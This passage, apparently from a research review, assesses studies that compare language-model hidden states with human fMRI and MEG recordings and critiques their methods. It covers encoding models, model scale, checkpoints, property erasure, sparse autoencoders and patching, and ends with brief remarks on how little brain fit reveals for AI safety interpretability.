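Larger models also more accurately predicted recordings from inside the skulls of ten epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast, though accuracy levelled off at around 7 billion weights. The trend held within one family of models trained on the same texts, so size seems to matter even when the training data do not change.

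In more recent work, brain prediction stops improving at an even smaller model size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three model families on nine people listening to stories from *The Moth*. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain responses as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference in brain score between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, and the 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower.

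It is not very surprising that models with more than 3 billion weights did not score higher. At 4.4 per cent per tenfold increase in size, going from 3 to 14 billion weights should raise the 3-billion model's score of 0.924 by only about 0.03. Nine listeners are barely enough to detect a gain of this size, since a difference of 0.028 between two other models in the same test had a p-value of 0.06. The models also received only 20 words of context, which gave the larger ones little chance to benefit from their better understanding of long passages. The drop in score below 3 billion weights is more robust, because it is several times larger than the 2023 trend predicts.

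Oota and colleagues also compressed individual models by storing the weights with less precision or deleting those closest to zero. Deleting half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its brain score only from 0.924 to 0.907. Compression often damaged the models' performance on tests of grammar, word forms and discourse, while the brain score mostly stayed the same. One method of reducing precision, GPTQ, was an exception and lowered both. The smallest models did well on the tests but had poor brain scores. Brain fit therefore does not always match skill on language tests, which is a problem for any explanation that treats it as a general measure of how well a model knows language.

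### Training

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, keeps the architecture and size fixed. *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) did this for four models with about 7 billion weights each. The fMRI data came from the earlier study of scene descriptions, in which six Japanese participants watched films and series. The researchers passed written descriptions of the story through each checkpoint to predict the viewers' brain responses from the activity of its feed-forward blocks.

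| Training text so far | Fit to the brain | Accuracy on question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion tokens | Rises sharply | Rises as the model begins to follow instructions |
| 10 to 300 billion | Falls | Stagnates |
| Over 300 billion | Rises slightly | Rises sharply |

The pattern appeared only when the descriptions were in a language the model had learned well. LLM-jp, which was trained on Japanese and English, showed it in both languages, while the English-centred OLMo models showed it only in English. The films and viewers were the same, so the changes depend on what the network has learned about a language and not simply on how much it has trained.

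The evidence for three distinct phases is weaker. Nakagi and colleagues focused on late layers, partly because those layers changed most between checkpoints, and their main curves come from one viewer. Predictions for some voxels in the temporal cortex still improved while overall brain fit fell. The final rise in fit is small, although the model's internal activity changed a great deal between the second and third phases. Intrinsic dimension followed brain fit through the first two phases but not the third, so it can't fully explain the changes in fit.

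Other checkpoint studies also found the early rise. In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), the fit of Pythia models began to rise after about 1 per cent of training (3 billion of roughly 300 billion tokens) and was stable by about 10 per cent (30 billion). The rise matches the first phase, but the fit then stayed stable instead of falling as it should have in the second. Pythia's training ends about where the third phase would begin, so it can't be used to test whether the fit recovers. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) also follows Pythia through training and reports that layers with a simpler geometry consistently fit the language regions better, but it leaves causal tests to future work.

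A model may need much less than a billion tokens of text to predict the brain well. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, about as much as a child might hear, nearly reached their best fit to brain responses. Further gains in next-word accuracy did not improve that fit. The sharp rise after a billion tokens may not contradict this, because a small model trained thoroughly on 100 million words is very different from a large one early in training.

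The kind of text a model is trained on matters too. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares five small networks trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code, and attributes the brain-like geometry to natural language. It averages over all 12 layers, which avoids picking a favourable one. But the people in the brain recordings were reading or listening to English, which the code models had hardly seen, so the difference could come from vocabulary as much as from anything abstract.

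### Removing linguistic properties

A more direct way to test whether some content matters is to delete it from the hidden states. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (Oota, Gupta and Toneva, 2022) does this with BERT and fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to one story. It removes six properties, one at a time: sentence length, the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, its main constituents (such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase), tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural.

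For each property, they fitted a regression that predicts the hidden states from the label, then subtracted its predictions from the hidden states. If a number in the hidden state averages 0.5 in past-tense sentences and 0.1 in present-tense ones, the subtraction removes this difference and keeps the variation within each tense. A classifier could identify the tense from layer 6 with 87 per cent accuracy before the subtraction and 44 per cent afterwards, which is no better than guessing between two options.

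Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered brain accuracy in every layer, while removing a random label did not. Grammar seemed to matter most for the peak in the middle layers. Across layers, the loss of brain accuracy correlated with the loss of information about main constituents at 0.451, tree depth at 0.443, and sentence length at 0.216. GPT-2 gave similar results. Much of the accuracy remained after the removal of all six properties, so they are only part of what the brain and the model share.

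The random label is a weak control, however, because Oota and colleagues drew a new one for each word, whereas most of the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence. Removing a real label therefore also removes some slow variation in the hidden states, which BOLD can follow. A random label for each sentence would have been a fairer control. As in the conversation study, the method also removes anything else correlated with the property, which could be a lot in a single story.

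Other evidence suggests that word meaning matters more than grammar. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* reviews work by Kauf and colleagues, who altered the sentences they gave to a model and compared its states with fMRI responses to the original sentences. They concluded that the content of the words contributes most to the match in the language network. The two results are compatible if words account for most of the fit and grammar helps determine which layers fit best.

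Some of the content that helps language models predict brain activity may be easy to put into words. *Open reviews* describes a study by Singh, Antonello and colleagues in which an AI model answered 35 plain questions about each moment of spoken stories. The answers predicted fMRI activity about as well as the much larger hidden states of a language model.

### Training a model towards or away from the brain

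Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, made models worse at predicting the brain and measured what else changed. They added a second output to BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model and trained it to predict fMRI responses to *Harry Potter* or *Moth* stories. At the same time, they trained the network to make this output fail while keeping the network's usual language performance. They trained control models the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order.

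On more than 200 language datasets, the models trained to fit brain responses less well did worse than the controls, especially on meaning and grammar. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. The results for GPT-2 were weaker. They just missed significance for *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and were inconsistent for the *Moth* stories. The comparison also includes only participants for whom the training lowered the model's fit to brain responses without harming its language performance.

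A simpler interpretation is that brain responses depend on the text, so a network can make them unpredictable only by discarding information about the text, which language tests also need. The control doesn't rule this out. Shuffled recordings have no consistent relationship to the words, so the control models had little to discard. A fairer control would train models to make some other signal unpredictable, one that the text predicts equally well, such as how often each word occurs in English.

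A model trained to match brain responses can also score well because a flexible network can learn to match nearly any fixed target. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia models to arrange 627 sentences in the same way as the fMRI responses of people who read them. Similarity, measured by centred kernel alignment, rose from 0.095 to 0.337. It also reached 0.31 when the brain responses were shuffled across sentences, and again when the target was random noise. Almost nine tenths of the improvement therefore needed no correct information about the brain.

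## Can a comparison with the brain show what a model represents?

So far, brain recordings have been better at suggesting what a language model represents than at confirming it. The basic argument is that we know roughly what some brain areas do, so if a layer of a network predicts activity in one of them, the layer probably contains the kind of information that area processes. This argument has weak points at almost every step. Recent studies have tried to repair them by naming the model's features, changing the model, or studying the words where prediction fails.

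### Reading a layer through a brain area

Other researchers had used neural networks to interpret brain recordings. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) instead used the recordings to interpret the networks. They argued that using a hidden state to predict each brain area separately should sort the state's contents into parts we can recognise. The numbers in a hidden state are in no particular order, but decades of experiments have partly mapped the brain's layout.

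The functions assigned to the areas came from an earlier listening experiment. Some areas, mostly in the temporal lobe, responded consistently both to disconnected words and to sentences and paragraphs. Others, including the angular gyrus and the precuneus, responded consistently only to sentences and paragraphs. A vector that predicts activity in the angular gyrus should therefore contain information about how words combine.

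Toneva and Wehbe used the *Harry Potter* brain recordings, which several later studies also used. For each of four networks, they compared a vector for the latest word with a vector for the latest ten words. The single-word vectors predicted the temporal areas. The ten-word vectors from BERT and two other networks predicted parts of both groups of areas, so they probably combine recent words with longer context. The ten-word vector from the fourth network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, predicted much less of either group. Toneva and Wehbe concluded that it keeps only long-range information.

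They also warned about reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain area. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experiments involve social reasoning, and that an area responds in 16 of those (80 per cent) and in 24 of the other 80 (30 per cent). Only 16 of the area's 40 responses, or 40 per cent, then come from experiments that involve social reasoning, even though the area responds more often in those experiments than in the others.

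To avoid this mistake, Toneva and Wehbe interpreted a match between a layer and a brain area only if other studies had established what the area does during a similar task, or if a labelled property of the text explained the same part of the brain signal as the layer did. They tried the second approach on MEG recordings, using properties that word vectors were known to contain. A word's vector and its number of letters predicted a shared part of the signal over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. The vector and the word's part of speech did the same over the left front of the head at about 200 milliseconds.

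This is the most careful form of the argument, but it relies mostly on the labels. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property out of a network's states, could have found word length in the vector without any brain data. The recordings add information about the brain, namely where and when it responds to word length.

### Replacing BERT's attention with an average

Toneva and Wehbe then tried to learn something new about BERT. In one layer at a time, they set the query and key matrices to zero, so that softmax gave all tokens the same weight and each head returned a plain average of the previous layer's states. They expected this to worsen predictions of brain activity. It did in the deep layers, except the last, but in layers 1 to 6 it improved predictions for contexts of up to 25 words.

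They reasoned that if learned attention in these layers made BERT less like the brain, removing it might also make BERT better at language. They tested this with 13 kinds of sentence in which the model must choose the right form of a word, such as "were" rather than "was" in "The letters that the woman burned ___ old". The altered models did significantly better than the original in eight of the 13 tests. Altering layer 11, which worsened brain prediction most, brought no improvement in 12 of them.

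This was striking because a brain recording had led to a partly correct prediction about the model. But no single altered model did best on all eight tests. Altering layer 1 gave the best score in two tests, layer 2 in two and layer 6 in four. On one kind of sentence, altering layer 2 lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.72. With several altered models to choose from in each test, some improvements are likely even if the changes don't help on average. The brain fit and the grammar scores may also have improved for different reasons, since an average over many words changes slowly and slow features tend to fit the BOLD signal well.

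### Why a good fit is weak evidence about content

An encoding model is a probe whose target is a brain signal instead of a label. It therefore has all the weaknesses of probing, and nobody knows exactly what its target means. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate the weaknesses of probing with a pond into which someone throws block letters. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this doesn't mean the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe can find information in a network's states that the network never uses.

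The regression can also use any feature that correlates with the signal. Suppose a brain area responds to danger. In stories, words such as "gun", "scream" and "ran" occur mostly in dangerous scenes. By giving these words large weights, the regression can predict the area well from a layer that stores only which words it has seen. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that the layer represents danger, even if we are right about what the area does.

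Even two artificial networks whose functions we know completely can mislead a regression. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, and in which the same function can arise from very different hidden layers. A small example shows the problem. Take two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance, and three networks:

| Network | Output | Hidden layer stores |
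|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| B | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| C | $x_1 + x_2$ | Only the sum |

A's hidden layer predicts B's perfectly, although their outputs are uncorrelated. C's hidden layer explains only half the variance in A's, although A and C compute the same function. In the paper's simulations, networks with the same function predicted each other slightly better on average, but prediction depended much more on whether their hidden layers kept general information about the input or only what the task required.

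Language models and brains both retain a lot of information about the words they receive, so they may resemble A and B. This would also explain why such different architectures predict brain activity about equally well. The regression can only detect shared information, which is a much weaker finding than a shared mechanism.

The functions of the brain areas are also uncertain. Toneva and Wehbe relied on experimental results because researchers had no agreed theory of how the brain processes language. An area's label therefore often summarizes the experiments that people happened to run.

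Millière and Buckner argue that learning what a network does with its information requires interventions. In the account of causation they describe, one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. They apply this to attention weights too, saying that looking at the weights is not enough to show how information flows through a network. An encoding model changes nothing in the network, so it can't supply causal evidence by itself.

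### Sparse features and a nameless patch of cortex

One way to make hidden states easier to interpret is to replace them with named features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, by Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, does this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a long list of mostly inactive features. The autoencoder turned each 2,304-number hidden state from layer 12 of Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) into about 32,000 features. Eight people heard each of 200 sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner.

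For each voxel, a regression that sets most weights to zero selected a few features. A ridge regression then predicted the voxel's response from these features and surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the full hidden states did. Researchers can then label each selected feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

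The labels matched earlier findings. Of the 160 voxels that respond to abstract sentences, for instance, 156 had a negative weight for a feature for scenery and locations, and 144 had a positive weight for a feature for emotions. Surprisal alone was enough for voxels that respond to difficult sentences.

Lepori and colleagues then turned to voxels that responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither difficulty nor abstractness. In a cluster of 32 such voxels, the chosen features concerned people, including their relationships, actions and pronouns. The researchers fixed the cluster's ten features and searched the rest of the left hemisphere for the same pattern of weights. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 voxels with this pattern (80 per cent) lay in the left temporoparietal junction, an area linked to thinking about other people's minds. Of the voxels that the features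 predicted well but with a different pattern of weights, 23 per cent lay there.

This is a good result because the search used no information about where the voxels were, but it is mainly a result about the brain. The autoencoder had found the "people" feature in the model before anyone looked at a brain recording, and the recordings only showed that a patch of cortex responds to something similar.

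The study does have one finding about the model that methods without brain data would not provide. The autoencoder arranges its features in five nested sets, from the most general to the most specific. The first 128 features, 0.4 per cent of the total, made up a disproportionately large share of those that predicted the language regions. This suggests that the most general part of the model's representation is the part with a human counterpart. The result could also come from the measurements, since voxels are coarse and 200 sentences give few examples of any specific topic. Lepori and colleagues checked that enough specific features were active on the sentences, but they acknowledge that voxel data could be biased towards general ones.

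Labels can mislead here too. One of the two features chosen most often responds only to the first token of a sentence, so its average over the sentence depends on the number of tokens. If the first token's activation is 20, the average is 2.0 for a ten-token sentence and 1.25 for a sixteen-token one. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the average probably reflects how many rare words the tokenizer split into pieces. The feature predicts responses in many voxels, but it doesn't represent any topic or meaning.

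### Sixty-five properties of meaning

Another way to get named features is to choose the names in advance. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses language models to rate each content word, in context, on properties taken from cognitive neuroscience, such as motion, sound, time and pleasantness. Kolling and Toneva used 65 such properties and averaged the ratings over four models. The ratings' agreement with the judgements of 921 people reached 75 to 81 per cent of the noise ceiling.

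They then compared how well these 65 properties and the hidden states from layer 15 of LLaMA2-7B explained the brain signal in seven people listening to stories. The hidden states explained 3.9 per cent of the variance and the properties explained 2.8 per cent. The hidden states accounted for nearly all of the variance that the properties explained, and this shared part was 71 per cent of what the hidden states explained.

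The shared 71 per cent of the model's match with the brain may not all be about meaning. The regressions had no separate word-rate features, so some of it may be word rate. Two of the four rating models also belong to the Llama family. The comparison with human judgements makes it unlikely that the ratings merely reflect that family, but Kolling and Toneva do not rule out some effect.

The remaining 29 per cent could still include meaning, such as information about the plot, because LLaMA2 had 256 to 512 words of context while the ratings used ten tokens.

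Kolling and Toneva also removed properties one at a time. The most important, number, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the shared part, because the remaining properties could make up for most of the loss. Removing the top 20 together reduced the shared part by 27 per cent, while the reductions from removing each one separately added up to only 17 per cent. We therefore can't rank the properties by importance with much confidence.

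Properties such as face, body and music shared more variance with LLaMA2 than properties such as cognition and benefit, in the whole brain and in three of four language regions. This may be because LLaMA2 represents concrete things more fully, because the brain responds to them more strongly, or because the rating models judge them better. Probing LLaMA2 directly for all 65 properties would help separate these explanations and would not require brain scans.

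Researchers can go a step further by erasing a property from the hidden states and fitting the encoding model again. In the conversation study described earlier, Nakagi and colleagues also erased simpler information first and found that the purpose of an utterance still explained some brain activity of its own, which varied by brain region and between speaking and listening. Erasure shows which information in the states the brain prediction relies on, but not whether the language model relies on the same information, since the researchers edited only the copies of the states used in the regression.

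### Training a model to lose its brain fit

The 2026 experiment by Merlin and Toneva, which made models worse at predicting the brain, changed the network itself. The training had two goals, combined in one quantity to minimise:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{language}} + 10\,L_{\text{brain}}$$

The first part of the loss is the usual error in predicting words. The second is minus the squared correlation between the measured brain signal and the signal predicted by a linear output attached to the network. This output learns to predict the brain signal as well as it can, but the gradient's sign is reversed as it passes from the output into the network, so the network changes in ways that make the prediction worse. The correlation is squared because a strong negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one. Without the square, the network could lower the correlation just by flipping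 the sign of the prediction.

To erase tense from a hidden state with ordinary erasure, a researcher needs sentences labelled for tense. This method uses the brain recording in place of the labels, so the training can target information that nobody has named. Merlin and Toneva used their language tests to find out what that information was. The test items cover, for example, whether a verb agrees with its subject, what role a noun plays in an event, and whether a sentence contains a negation.

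The areas in which language ability dropped varied with the model and dataset. BERT trained on *Harry Potter* recordings became significantly worse in all five areas of language. BERT trained on the *Moth* stories became significantly worse only in meaning and grammar, and the small Llama model trained on the same stories became significantly worse in grammar and word forms. Averaged over all combinations of model and dataset, none of the five areas showed a significant difference by itself. The scores count how often one model significantly beat the other, so they don't measure how much ability was lost.

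If the brain recordings picked out a particular kind of information, we would expect roughly the same profile each time. The variation fits better with the simpler explanation given earlier, a general loss of information about the text. The linear output is another limitation, because a network can keep the same information in a form that a linear function can't read.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) had earlier fine-tuned BERT on brain recordings in the hope of adding information relevant to the brain. Merlin and Toneva's brain-trained models did better than the control models in every setting, but the controls had gone through the adversarial training with shuffled brain images, which could have harmed them. Compared with the original models, the brain-trained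 ones did better in most settings and worse in some. This is modest evidence that brain recordings contain something useful for language tasks, but it doesn't identify what that is.

### Sentiment heads

A more targeted intervention is to locate the part of a model that performs a particular function and then disable it. Sagimbayeva and Dong (2025), in *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs*, looked for heads that process sentiment and tested whether disabling them lowered the model's fit to brain activity. Kumar and colleagues compared heads by the grammar they detect, but did not change the model.

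They took 92 sentences from the *Harry Potter* chapter and wrote a version of each with the opposite sentiment, for example by changing "hated" to "loved". They ran the model on both versions, then replaced one head's output on the original with its output on the rewritten version, a technique called activation patching. If this made the model more than 5 per cent worse at judging the sentiment, they counted the head as a sentiment head. Finally, they patched all of these heads together and refitted the encoding model to the eight readers.

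Patching the heads under study lowered brain prediction in the language regions more than patching the same number of random heads from the same layers, but the difference was not significant. Patching random heads was supposed to have no effect, yet it slightly raised the brain fit, and that increase was significant.

The test sentences may be the main problem. Of the 92 sentences, 63 were negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would get 63 right. The standard GPT-2 got 64 right by answering "negative" 87 times. The researchers instead used a version trained on the sentiment of tweets, because patching affected it most. That version answered "positive" for 78 sentences when only 29 were positive, so it got at most 43 right. Heads that matter to such a poor classifier may have little to do with how the model processes sentiment in a story.

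Patching alone can show that a head affects the model's judgement of sentiment. If this experiment succeeded, adding the brain recordings would show whether the information the head contributes is also related to readers' brain activity. That would be valuable because it would help explain why the model predicts the recordings, but our evidence about the head's role in the model would still come from the patching.

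### Models specialised for one domain

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, changed what a model specialises in and checked which brain areas it then predicted better. They made versions of three base models for six domains, which were sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and reasoning. They made one set by only adding an instruction at the start of the input to focus on the domain, and another by fine-tuning the model on text from the domain. They tested both sets on three datasets, two of people listening to stories and one of people reading sentences.

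The brain areas for each domain came mostly from Neurosynth, a database that combines published fMRI studies to map where they report activity for a given term. For each area, the researchers ranked the six versions by how much better they predicted activity inside the area than outside it. If the matching version always ranks first, such as the social version in the social areas, the average rank is 1. The average expected by chance is 3.5. The main score is 3.5 minus the average rank, so a positive score means that specialisation has the expected effect. For the sentence dataset, which has five areas, the chance rank is 3.

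| Base model | Instruction only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion weights | 0.49 (p < 0.001) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.17 (p = 0.051) | 0.37 (p = 0.033) |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.26 (p = 0.058) | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |

The table gives averages over the 62 people in all three datasets. The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12 of them. Control versions did not show the same pattern, including those instructed to be experts in zebra stripes or typewriter repair and those trained on text in pirate English. The pirate English training changed the models' predictions nearly four times as much as the real specialisation did.

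The effect is consistent but small. In the story data, the matching version's correlation with the brain signal was 0.0002 to 0.0013 higher than those of the other five. Some of the ranking effect also comes from the choice of settings, such as which layer to use. When Sourati and colleagues assigned the versions to the wrong areas and tuned the settings in the same way, the average score was still 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the right assignment. Tuning could therefore account for more than half of the unpooled average, although the difference between the two scores was significant (p = 0.0002).

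Specialisation barely changed overall accuracy. In the dataset with 49 listeners, instructions changed LLaMA's whole-brain accuracy by 0.1 per cent and fine-tuning changed it by 1.0 per cent. Neither change was significant, so an average over the cortex would not have shown the effect.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on text already represents these domains, and that specialisation brings the representations out. The success of the instructions supports this, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights. But an instruction to focus on people may just make the hidden states reflect words about people more strongly, and the social areas respond to such words. A control that listed a domain's vocabulary without an instruction did worse than the instruction in seven of nine comparisons, so the words of the instruction are probably not the whole explanation.

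Brain data revealed a difference between instructions and fine-tuning that did not appear in behavioural tests. The spatial version produced by instructions predicted the spatial areas better in all six story comparisons, while the fine-tuned spatial version was at chance. In the behavioural tests, the spatial versions were among the more specialised in every base model. The two methods seem to have changed the hidden states in different ways. Comparing the hidden states without brain data also revealed a difference, as fine-tuning had moved the six versions between 1.4 and 6.8 times further apart than instructions had. But that comparison could not show that the change was towards spatial content.

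### Learning from the errors

The studies so far start from what a model predicts well, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, started from the errors. They used MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* and of one person listening to stories from *The Moth*. They used a regression to predict the response to each word from layer 7 of GPT-2 XL, then ranked the sentences by average squared prediction error.

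Reading through thousands of errors is hard, so other language models did part of the work. GPT-3 compared samples from the 100 worst-predicted and the 100 best-predicted sentences and proposed differences between the two groups. A second model checked how often each difference held for new pairs of sentences. The leading proposals for *Harry Potter* included emotional intensity, conflict between characters, body language, and characters interacting with their surroundings. Ten people then judged pairs of sentences and agreed more with the highest-ranked proposals than with the lowest-ranked ones.

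From these lists, Zhou and colleagues identified two kinds of knowledge that GPT-2 XL seems to lack, social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. To test this, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 33,000 questions about people's feelings and another on 16,000 questions about everyday physical tasks. Both versions predicted the brain signal better than the original at most sensors from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word. Social training helped more with words that human raters had marked as social, and physical training helped more with physical words. Each advantage appeared in a 75-millisecond window. The models predicted words about equally well, so a general improvement in language probably does not explain these results.

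The evidence for the two gaps is uneven. The second-highest proposal for *Harry Potter* was complex sentence structure, which Zhou and colleagues did not pursue. For the *Moth* stories, only one of the top ten proposals was significant, and it was about fiction or exaggeration. Squared error also depends on the size of the response. If an exciting sentence evokes a response twice as large and the model explains the same share of it, the squared error is four times as large. A response to an emotional scene may also reflect the reader's own arousal, which a representation of the text need not include.

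Even so, this seems to me the most useful way to apply brain data to a model, because it produces claims that researchers can test without a scanner. Ordinary probing starts with a property that somebody thought of, whereas here the prediction errors suggested the properties, and fine-tuning gave a partial check. A stronger check would test whether the original model answers social and physical questions badly, and whether the worst-predicted sentences are the ones it misunderstands. GPT-2 XL is also old and small, so a gap found in it may have closed in newer models. Zhou and colleagues repeated some analyses on Llama 2, but their fine-tuning tests used GPT-2 XL.

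### If you need to know what a model represents

A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model tracks which characters in a story know that a letter was burned can test this directly. The researcher writes stories in which a character does or doesn't see the fire, trains a probe on the hidden states, changes the states along the direction the probe finds, and checks whether the model's answers about the character change too. Each step has known weaknesses, but the labels are clear and the test is causal. A brain recording would add little, because we would need both a brain area that responds to this distinction and little else, and a signal strong enough to show it. In the study by Kolling and Toneva, LLaMA2 explained only about 4 per cent of the variance, even in a selection of the cleaner voxels.

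Brain data are more useful when nobody has a list of properties to look for. The recordings are also public and fixed, so researchers can reuse them for each new model without any new labelling. They could also use them to detect changes in a model that behavioural tests miss, as they did for the spatial versions. But such a result is only a reason to look inside the model, and the effects so far have been too small to rely on for a single model and a single person.

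Merlin and Toneva mention that some researchers think models more like the brain would be safer and more trustworthy. Their own tests measured grammar, meaning and related abilities, and none of the studies in this section measured whether a model was honest or followed instructions. A model could represent stories much as a listener does and still behave badly.

The comparison also misses any information in a model that people don't process while they listen or read, which matters a great deal for safety. If a model represents which tokens a training procedure tends to reward, for example, no brain area will respond to that information, and the encoding model will give it no weight. A poor fit to the brain is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a representation, and a model that fits well may still contain others that the comparison misses.
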